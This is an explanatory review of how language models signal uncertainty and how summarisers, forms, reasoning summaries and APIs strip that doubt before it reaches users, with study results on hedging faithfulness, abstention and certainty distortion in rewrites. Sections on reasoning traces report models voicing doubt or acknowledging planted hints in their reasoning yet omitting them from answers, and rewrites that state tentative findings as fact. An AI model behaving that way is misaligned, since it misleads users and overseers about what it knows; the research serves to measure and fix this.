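# How a Language Model's Uncertainty Is Kept or Lost Inside Larger Products

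## How a model signals doubt and what a product does to its output

Some of what a large language model writes is wrong, but the model can also give evidence of how likely an answer is to be wrong. It can write "probably", attach a percentage, or reply that it does not know. An uncertainty signal is any such evidence that a later program or a person can use. Many people never read the model's words directly, because other software first shortens them, copies them into a database, merges them with other material or reads them aloud. Any of these steps can remove the uncertainty signal while keeping the claim it applied to.

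In an invented example, someone asks a kitchen speaker when the city museum opens on a public holiday. The model behind the speaker writes, "The museum probably opens at ten on public holidays, but I could not confirm this year's hours." A second program, which has to keep replies short, changes this to "The museum opens at ten on holidays." A third program enters "10:00" in a form's box for the opening time. The speaker reads the box and announces, "It opens at ten."

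The time stayed the same throughout, but the first rewrite dropped the "probably" and the failed check. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) calls this kind of change certainty distortion, in which a rewrite that should have kept a text's meaning makes it sound more or less sure. The form then made things worse in another way, which *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) calls confidence laundering, because a tidy "10:00" looks ready for use no matter how unreliable the answer behind it was.

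The form is close to a real one. Websites describe their opening hours to search engines in a shared format, and Google's *OpeningHoursSpecification* page lists its five fields: opening time, closing time, day of the week, and the first and last dates on which the entry applies. None of these fields records how certain the hours are. A blank opening time can't mean "unknown" either, because Language Research Technology's *Schema.org Vocabulary*, a copy of the format's official wording, defines a place with no opening time as closed.

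A product can still show the doubt if its makers build a place for it. In *'Tis the season*, Sidi (2015) announced that Google Maps and Google Search would warn people when a business had not listed its hours for an upcoming holiday. According to Marqii's *2026 Holiday List*, a help page for businesses, the warning now reads "Hours might differ" and disappears once the business confirms its hours.

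### The kinds of signal

The most common signal is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "reportedly". AI systems mostly convey doubt this way rather than with numbers, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). A hedge shows that something is in doubt but gives only a rough idea of how much. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readings of "likely" vary less. Among the older surveys collected in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), one found an average reading of 72%, and another found that the middle half of readings ran from 55% to 85%. Context also affects how people read these words. People took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, although the two were equally common.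 Speakers also sometimes hedge only to be polite, so a "might" in the human text a model learned from may not reflect any doubt.

The second half of the museum answer is even harder to quantify. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people scored the confidence of sentences from 0 to 100, and they gave scores between 25 and 45 to one that began "I cannot confirm the specific day".

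Stated percentages may not solve this problem, because a model writes "70%" in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces the number to match a calculation inside it. Round figures also suggest that the percentages are imprecise. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five as approximations, and that a machine's percentage can suggest an exactness it does not have. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess people's age at death and to state the chance that each guess fell within a given number of years. GPT-4o and three other models gave only rounded figures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded only 18% of the time.

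At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token (word fragment) it might write next, and software can record the probability of the one it chose. It is harder to get from these token probabilities to the probability that a claim is true. Suppose a model answers that a museum opens at ten, using three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying them gives 0.36, the probability of that exact wording. A common alternative, defined in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is the geometric mean, here the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Neither figure is the chance that the museum opens at ten. *I-CALM* (2026) adds that an answer's wording and length distort such scores. If the model could equally have written "10 a.m." or "ten o'clock", the probability of that meaning is split between the versions. Grouping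 answers by meaning helps. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants, are remarkably well calibrated when measured this way.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how many answers agree. If 45 of 50 do, the agreement is 90%. This needs no access to the model's internal workings, and it catches answers that the model is more or less guessing. It cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found that agreement predicted correctness only weakly. When at least 80% of the answers to a science question from gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. In an experiment described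 in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Tan and colleagues isolated the worst case, in which all fifteen samples gave the same wrong answer. They measured how reliably a disagreement score told wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for the unanimous ones.

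The last signal is abstention, in which the model declines to answer because the answer is not available to it. Research papers often use the word more broadly. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, covers three reasons for not answering: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would be unsafe. Only the first two are informative about the chance of error, and a product that records all three as "no answer" loses that distinction. A model can also abstain without saying "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses high uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question.

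A model's abstention is weaker evidence of ignorance than it appears. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers gave models questions that included "Unknown" as an option. When a model chose "Unknown", they removed that option and asked again. The models then answered about 66% of these questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

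These signals can also contradict each other within a single model. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model wrongly signalled certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to give a number. Replacing that model's hedges with numerical scores would have made its signal much worse.

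### Truth, calibration and sounding sure

Correctness, expressed certainty and calibration are easy to confuse. The answer "The museum opens at ten" is correct if the museum does open at ten. Its expressed certainty is how sure the wording sounds. Calibration is how closely the confidence stated across a set of answers matches the share that prove correct, so it can't be judged from a single answer.

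Suppose a model answers 100 questions about museum opening hours and puts 80% beside each answer. If 80 answers are right, it is calibrated on those questions. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Now suppose it puts 90% beside half of the answers and 70% beside the other half, and gets 45 and 35 of them right. It is again calibrated with 80 correct answers, but a person can now see which half most needs checking with the museum. Calibration alone does not guarantee this, since a model that puts 80% beside every answer and gets 80 right is also calibrated.

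Conversely, a model's stated probabilities can be far too high but still rank its answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, state its probability for each, and then try them. They removed problems that were faulty or already solved, which left 87.

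| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model solved nine research problems, a remarkable result, but its own probability estimates implied about 54. It still did better on the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, solving 23.5% of them compared with 7.1% of the rest. A product that showed users these percentages would mislead them badly, but one that used them only to decide which problem to try first would do better than chance. The exact ratio between the two success rates deserves little weight because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems.

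Calibration also does not carry over from one task to another. On its most confident answers in the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. When the same model had to spot artificial faces in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Difficulty explains some of this. Across the tests that Michael and colleagues ran, models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration, since the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

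The certainty a model expresses in words can differ from its internal confidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) points out that a system with perfectly calibrated internal probabilities can still mislead people if every sentence it writes is a flat assertion. Some researchers therefore also measure how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence, which *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls faithful calibration. A model that is wrong most of the time could still score well on this measure if its wording matched its internal confidence.

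### The parts of a product

Many products built around a model have roughly the same parts. In retrieval, the product searches for documents, and in generation, the model writes an answer from them. A checking step, often a second model, compares the answer with the documents. Storage keeps the result for later use, and display shows it on a screen or plays it through a loudspeaker. A handoff is the point where one component passes its result to the next.

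Doubt can arise in any of these parts, not only in the model. Retrieval may find only last year's holiday hours, or the checker may find no sentence that supports "ten". *VerifAI* (2026), a search engine for biomedical questions, shows the checker's verdict on screen by colouring supported sentences green, partly supported ones orange, contradicted ones red and those without a reference grey. The colours show how well the documents support a sentence, not how confident the model was when it wrote it.

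### Following a signal from one part to the next

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, survey research on what happens to a signal as it moves through such a system. They argue that a score means little without its context, and their framework comes down to five questions about any signal:

- What is it about? It may concern an output, a missing piece of information, or the conditions under which the whole system operates. In the museum answer, "probably" is about the output and "could not confirm" is about missing information.
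- What is it for? It can flag likely errors, decide the system's next step, change how later runs work, inform a person, or serve as evidence in an audit or approval.
- Where is it recorded? The possibilities are inside the model's handling of one request, in data that other components can read, in something a person sees, or in lasting documents such as audit records.
- Whose doubt does it express: the model's, the surrounding system's or a person's?
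- Who acts on it?

As doubt moves through a product, it can change in whose it is, what it concerns and what can use it. In the survey's main example, an employee asks an office assistant whether they can approve an exception to buy a laptop for a contractor. Retrieval finds rules for employees and very little about contractors. The model drafts an answer and has some internal confidence in it, but nothing outside the model can use that confidence yet. The system then copies the confidence into its own data, where it can trigger a retry or a referral to a human. If support remains weak, the employee sees a warning that the policy seems not to cover contractors and that a person should review the case. This warning expresses the system's doubt about whether the rules cover the case, rather than the model's doubt about its draft. If there are many such cases, they may be added to a governance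 record as evidence about whether the assistant is fit for this kind of question.

Xia and colleagues think that signals often lose their meaning before their numerical values change. A later component may receive a checker's score for one passage intact but treat it as a score for the whole answer. A rough indicator that is good enough for choosing which answers to inspect may end up being used to decide which ones to release. Richer signals are also harder to pass on, because a single number fits almost any interface, while a range or a list of alternatives needs a receiving component that can read it. The choice of carrier, the form in which a signal travels with a result, is therefore a separate design decision.

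The survey sorts the research into three levels by who or what uses the uncertainty signal. At the first level, the model uses it while handling a single request, for instance to stop a line of reasoning that looks unpromising. At the second, other components of the system use it. At the third, users, organisations and auditors outside the technical system respond to it. This is also where overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong, causes harm. Research is most developed at the first level and least developed at the third.

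The levels also determine where a loss can still be repaired. Xia and colleagues hold that governance at the third level cannot restore a signal that disappeared between components at the second. This follows from their definitions more than from any experiment, but the museum case supports it. Once the form holds only "10:00", a company rule that the speaker must mention any doubt has no effect, because the form records none. An auditor who reads every stored entry will find only opening times. Later software cannot recover the doubt from the form either, and *LProp* (2026) warns that when a handoff passes on a result without its uncertainty, the next steps may treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise. A log of the model's full output would let an investigator recover the "probably" afterwards, though not in time for the person who asked. Someone could also get new evidence by asking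 the model again or telephoning the museum, but the stored "10:00" gives nobody a reason to do so.

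## How much of the model's doubt reaches its output

A product can't pass on doubt that is lost before the model's output reaches its software. The software receives only the text of the model's answer and whatever else the provider's API returns with it. A model may answer a question differently on every attempt, yet the product may receive just one of those answers, stated as fact. The model may also express doubt in its reasoning but leave it out of the reply. The API may withhold the token probabilities as well.

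### Whether hedges match internal confidence

Comparing a model's wording with its internal confidence requires a number for each. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) splits each answer into separate assertions and uses a second model to score how decisive each one sounds, from 0 to 1. It measures the tested model's confidence in an assertion as the share of 20 further answers that agree with it. The faithfulness of an answer is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers. If a model answers "The museum opens at ten", with a decisiveness of 1, but only 12 of the 20 further answers agree, the gap is 0.4 and the faithfulness score is 0.6.

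The overall score weights every confidence level equally, so a model can't score well just by sounding sure on questions it can answer easily. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. A model that always sounded exactly half sure would score about 0.75, even though its wording would carry no information about its confidence. A score below 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that the wording follows the confidence.

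Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many answers contained no hedge even when the model was very unsure. With the best of several simple prompts for each set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

MetaFaith proposes a fix of the same name, a standing instruction that describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedges. The instruction raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple one. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple instruction and 0.75 with the MetaFaith instruction. A version that kept the example hedges but dropped the description of the model scored 0.68 or 0.69, so most of that gain came from showing the model how to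 hedge.

These scores depend on how people read hedges, so they may underrate a model that uses hedges consistently but differently from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90% confident, people would misread it, but software could learn what the word meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, it calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing that hedge, then used seven measures to check how stable and distinct those averages were.

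The values worked out for hedges did not transfer well to other sets of questions. For one of GPT-5's hedges, the value was off by 0.11 on average for new questions from the same set and by 0.26 for questions from other sets. Different hedges also had similar averages. Most models seemed to keep their hedges in a fairly steady order from task to task, largely because the ranking included unhedged sentences. When the researchers removed those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Software can probably learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but much less from whether the model used "probably" or "possibly". The study proposes no fix of its own, but the researchers tested a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models and found that it made their hedges even harder to tell apart by confidence.

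*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the prompt. The model learns to write a confidence number after each sentence, and training rewards it when the number matches the agreement among its repeated answers. The model must also predict what share of its numbers will match. If it predicts *p* and the true share is *g*, the prediction scores 1 − (*p* − *g*)². When an answer's faithfulness is above average, training multiplies the credit for that answer by 1 plus this score. A perfect prediction doubles the credit, while a prediction of 0.9 when the true share is 0.5 multiplies it by 1.84. A separate model then turns the confidence numbers into hedges.

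The researchers scored the results with a revised measure that covers only the range of confidence a model actually uses:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| With MetaFaith prompts | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| New method, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| New method, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For comparison, with MetaFaith prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The new method also worked about equally well at low and high confidence, whereas the original models did badly at the low end. This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model's stated doubt follow its internal confidence, although the researchers trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters. The trained Llama model still answered only 41% of questions correctly. The hedges also depend on a second model's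 rewrite, which adds a step where a product could lose them.

All three studies compare the model's wording with its own consistency, whereas *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compares it with correctness. On a set of hard factual questions, the confidence that GPT-5 mini's wording conveyed differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. Adding a one-sentence instruction to hedge when unsure cut this to 34 points, which is still a large error.

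### What training does to hedging

A base model usually becomes an assistant through several stages of training. It first learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it then learns to write the kind of reply that raters prefer, and if they favour replies that sound sure, it will learn to drop its hedges. A further stage rewards correct answers on tasks that software can check, such as maths problems.

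The developers of Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, released a copy after each stage, so researchers can look for the point at which hedging suffers. The *MetaFaith* study scored the 8-billion-parameter versions on the faithfulness scale described above:

| Stage completed | No instruction about doubt | Best simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Example answers | 0.40 | 0.52 |
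| Preference training | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Checkable rewards | 0.38 | 0.55 |

In this family of models, the score without an instruction to express doubt fell most when the model learned from example answers. Preference training did not change that score, so it does not appear to be the main cause of the fall. The later stages slightly improved the model's response to an instruction to express doubt. These differences are small and come from one family, so they may not hold for other developers' models, which are trained with different raters and data.

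*AbstentionBench* measured abstention through the same stages of training. Over the first two stages, the models mostly got better at declining unanswerable questions. But when questions left out information needed for an answer, abstention dropped sharply as soon as the models began to imitate examples. The researchers suspect that the examples included few questions of this kind. Abstention then fell again when the models were trained with checkable rewards, perhaps because they were rewarded for correct answers but not for saying that no answer exists.

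Training for long reasoning had a clearer effect. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built on. Reasoning training cut abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in maths and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. Raising s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the reward covers, and the 2026 method in the previous section uses it to make stated confidence more faithful.

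### Doubts left in the reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long working text, called a trace, before it gives its answer. If a product keeps only the answer, it loses any doubt that appears only in the trace. *AbstentionBench* found that the reasoning models it tested often expressed uncertainty in their traces but then gave definitive answers.

Passing on every doubt in a reasoning trace could overstate the model's uncertainty, because the model may raise a doubt and then resolve it. In *AbstentionBench*, an automated judge more often counted replies to answerable questions as abstentions when it read the traces as well as the answers. The problem was worst for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

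*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) looked for unexpressed doubt in models that interpret video. It used 1,404 pairs of tests built from simulated physical scenes. In each pair, one test had a definite answer and the other did not, because a wall hid the event, the video stopped too soon, or the question itself had no answer. In one scene, two balls enter a tunnel and the model has to say which comes out first.

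When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the best of 16 models declined to answer 49% of the unanswerable tests, and GPT-5 Pro declined 18%. When the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5 Pro declined 64% of the unanswerable tests and wrongly declined fewer than 2% of the answerable ones. The instruction therefore brought out much of the missing doubt. It had little effect in some scenes, however. With or without it, the models almost never declined to answer when asked whether a block would slide off a surface.

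The researchers also examined about 100 invented answers from each of six models. Qwen3-VL Think raised a doubt in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer in 24% of cases, the highest rate of the six. A product that searched that model's reasoning for doubt would still have missed about three quarters of its invented answers.

Some of the doubt missing from the model's text was present in its internal calculations. Pramono and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal values of Qwen3-VL-8B for one kind of scene and tested it on another. Its best score for separating answerable from unanswerable tests was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. They then added the pattern associated with unanswerable tests to the model's internal values as it worked. This raised the share of answerable tests it declined from 11% to 60%, so the pattern can affect what the model writes. In Qwen the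 effect appeared only when the prompt had already invited "I don't know" as an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that when reasoning models are given unsolvable problems, their internal calculations reflect that no solution exists but their output does not. Reading such patterns requires access to the model's internals, which a product that rents a closed model over the internet does not have.

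The wording of a reasoning trace is also an unreliable guide to the model's confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored traces from seven models step by step. Reasoning training alone did not make the wording more faithful to the models' confidence, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed to help these.

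They also found that how closely a model's wording matches its internal confidence depends on how one measures that confidence. On a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote steps with an average decisiveness of 0.55. Its average confidence was 0.61 based on token probabilities, 0.70 based on repeated sampling, and 0.82 based on a method that also uses the model's internal values. Its wording roughly matched the first estimate but was much too cautious compared with the last. The model got only 11% of the answers right, so it was far too sure by any of these measures. The differences between methods also weaken the evidence from the wording studies above, which rely on repeated sampling alone.

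Models omit more than doubt from their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often models acknowledged hints about the answer that researchers had placed in the question. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. This result concerns hints rather than doubt, but it shows that information in a model's trace can be entirely missing from its answers.

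Many products can't read the model's full reasoning trace. According to *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a set of tests posted on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 expose only a summary of their reasoning, as do all the GPT and Gemini models it covered. A product can use a doubt from the original trace only if the summary includes it.

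### What the programming interface returns

Token probabilities, which developers call logprobs because the interface returns them as logarithms, used to come with the answer as an extra signal that needed no second request. In 2025, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* described them as typically unavailable from commercial interfaces, and developers have since reported them disappearing from newer models.

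At OpenAI, whether a model returns token probabilities depends on whether it is a reasoning model. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a team that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini reports that it had to remove its request for token probabilities. A reply adds that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that developers can expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

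Turning reasoning off can make token probabilities available again, but not for every kind of output. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence score for classification labels got token probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. When the same developer required the reply to follow a fixed data format, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both returned an empty list instead of probabilities. Products use fixed formats to fill database fields, which often have no room for a hedge either.

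In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the developer J_Kvt reports a similar gap in Google's newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities through either of Google's interfaces, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a fault or a decision. Since support varies by model, setting and output format, a product that relies on token probabilities can lose them in a routine upgrade. If the list of probabilities comes back empty, the product's software needs to treat the model's uncertainty as unknown rather than as zero.

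How much of the model's doubt a product loses depends partly on whether the model reasons before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that handle images and text, and found that reasoning inflates the probability of the final answer. If a model has already written "so the museum opens at ten" in its reasoning, the word "ten" is easy to predict when the answer begins, whether or not the museum opens at ten. In the study, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers as the reasoning went on, so a high probability after long reasoning may show only that the model has stuck to its own conclusion.

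Token probabilities can still be useful, as results for gpt-oss-120b suggest. OpenAI released this model for anyone to run, so researchers can read its probabilities directly. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* measured how well five signals separated its right answers from its wrong ones on three sets of factual questions, again on the scale where 0.5 is chance:

| Signal | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
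|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges, no instruction | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Hedges, told to hedge if unsure | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Stated number | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

On SimpleQA, the hardest of the three, this model's unprompted hedges were no better than chance at indicating which answers were wrong, while its token probabilities were clearly informative. However, the probabilities were useful only for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct, as with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates for the geometry problems. They differed from the model's accuracy on the same questions by an average of 69 percentage points.

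A developer without token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which did about as well as token probabilities on two of the three datasets. Repeated answers were the best signal on SimpleQA, but each one is another request that adds expense and delay. Both methods have to be in place when the model answers. If the product has used neither and the reply contains no hedge, the next component receives the claim with no indication of the model's uncertainty.

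## Summarising and rewriting

The next component in a product can remove a hedge from a model's answer. Many products use a second model to shorten an answer, put it in plainer words or condense a document that a person wrote. An instruction to keep the meaning does not specify how certain the result should sound.

### Measuring a change in certainty

One early approach was to count expressions of doubt. Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, had GPT-4 summarise 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog. GPT-4 then sorted the expressions of uncertainty into five types, and for each one in a summary, the researchers looked for one of the same type in the closest passage of the article. Of the 632 expressions in the summaries, 67% had a match. Only 49% of the expressions in those passages had a match in the summaries.

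These figures are weak evidence that the summaries lost the articles' doubts. The summaries were less than a quarter as long as the articles, so they had to leave a lot out. One of the five types covered phrases such as "I have to go", which express no doubt about a fact. Linguists who checked two of the articles found that GPT-4's labels were only about 80% accurate.

A count of hedges also depends on which words are on the list. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos about medicine. Summarising tended to remove conversational hedges and add a smaller number of formal ones. Counting only formal hedges would have made the summaries look more cautious than the videos.

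*From 'May' to 'Is'*, the study that defined certainty distortion, compares how sure two whole texts sound. If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change made by a rewrite is:

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in a collection for which δ is not zero. If three of ten rewrites sound surer than their originals and one sounds less sure, the distortion is 40%, made up of 30% upward and 10% downward.

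The researchers compared texts in pairs instead of measuring *c* for each one, because the scores bunched together near the top of the scale when they tried scoring texts separately. One existing classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. For the comparisons, GPT-5.4 mini read both texts side by side, with no label to show which was the original, and rated which was surer on a five-point scale with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It rated each pair twice, once in each order. If the two ratings agreed on direction but not on strength, the researchers used the weaker one. If they were in opposite directions, the pair counted as a tie.

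The researchers tested an early version of this judge on sentences they had made more or less certain. It detected 99 of 100 decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 increases. It also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, and nine of those 13 were reported as increases. Some of the distortion in the results below may therefore come from the judge's errors, particularly where the rates are low.

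The researchers also compared the judge with 129 people, who each rated 20 pairs from a set of 240. The people agreed only weakly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. The judge is a reasonable substitute for the average reader, but an individual reader will often disagree with it about a particular sentence.

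### How often rewriting changes certainty

Between March and May 2026, the researchers had five models rewrite single sentences. Each model paraphrased 397 research findings and also rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist might. It then paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and put them into plain language for patients. The researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences because they expressed uncertainty, so the rates for ordinary reports may differ. This table gives the share of rewrites that changed the expressed certainty:

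| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The plain-language task mostly had the lowest rates, perhaps because its instructions were the strictest. They required the model to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation.

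In one X-ray report, a radiologist saw more empty space than usual behind the breastbone and wrote that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), among other diagnoses, might explain it. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD, stating a possible explanation as fact. A clinician who read only the paraphrase might begin treating COPD without considering the alternatives. A check for missing medical terms would not necessarily catch this change, because the paraphrase still mentions both the space and the disease.

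A rewrite can also make a claim sound more certain by changing a verb. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves" in a paraphrase about the effects of a single meal. In the news task, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced a statement that studies "provide evidence" about regrowing tissue with "Scientists have discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept phrases such as "We find", which may be why its news rewrites changed certainty least often.

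Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered certainty about equally often in science. In radiology, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 70B mostly lowered it.

The models were especially likely to make tentative sentences sound more certain. Among the quarter of scientific findings that sounded least certain, every model except GPT-5.4 nano did this to between 50% and 75%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of the findings that already sounded most certain.

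Most of these changes were slight. When the researchers counted only the pairs in which the judge called one text "clearly" more certain, distortion in the news task fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. An older classifier, trained on human ratings, also gave lower figures than the judge, at 25% to 42% for the science tasks and 3% to 13% for radiology. It is poor at detecting increases in certainty, so it probably misses some. The rate of distortion therefore depends heavily on the measure, but by both measures it was higher in science than in radiology, and higher in news writing than in paraphrasing.

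Larger models did not reliably do better. In the news task, the results by model family were:

| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
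| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The larger Claude models raised certainty less often than the smallest one but lowered it about as often. The full GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so its errors in this task usually made findings sound weaker than the scientists had. In X-ray paraphrasing, model size made no consistent difference. Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27.4% of sentences, compared with 29.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

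Because products rewrite whole documents more often than single sentences, the researchers had the five original models rewrite 500 research abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched each claim in the rewrite to its counterpart in the source, then compared their certainty. The models changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of matched claims in the abstracts, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. In the X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of matched claims.

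These rates are per claim, so the chance that a document contains at least one change is higher. If a model changed 20% of claims independently, a summary with five claims would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one change. The document results are less certain than the sentence results because the researchers did not check the matching step against human judgments. The measure also leaves out claims dropped from the rewrite, so it could miss the removal of a warning that had its own sentence in the source.

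### Repeated rewriting

A product may rewrite the same text several times, for instance when an assistant condenses its stored notes. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, for up to five rounds. They compared every version with the original sentence.

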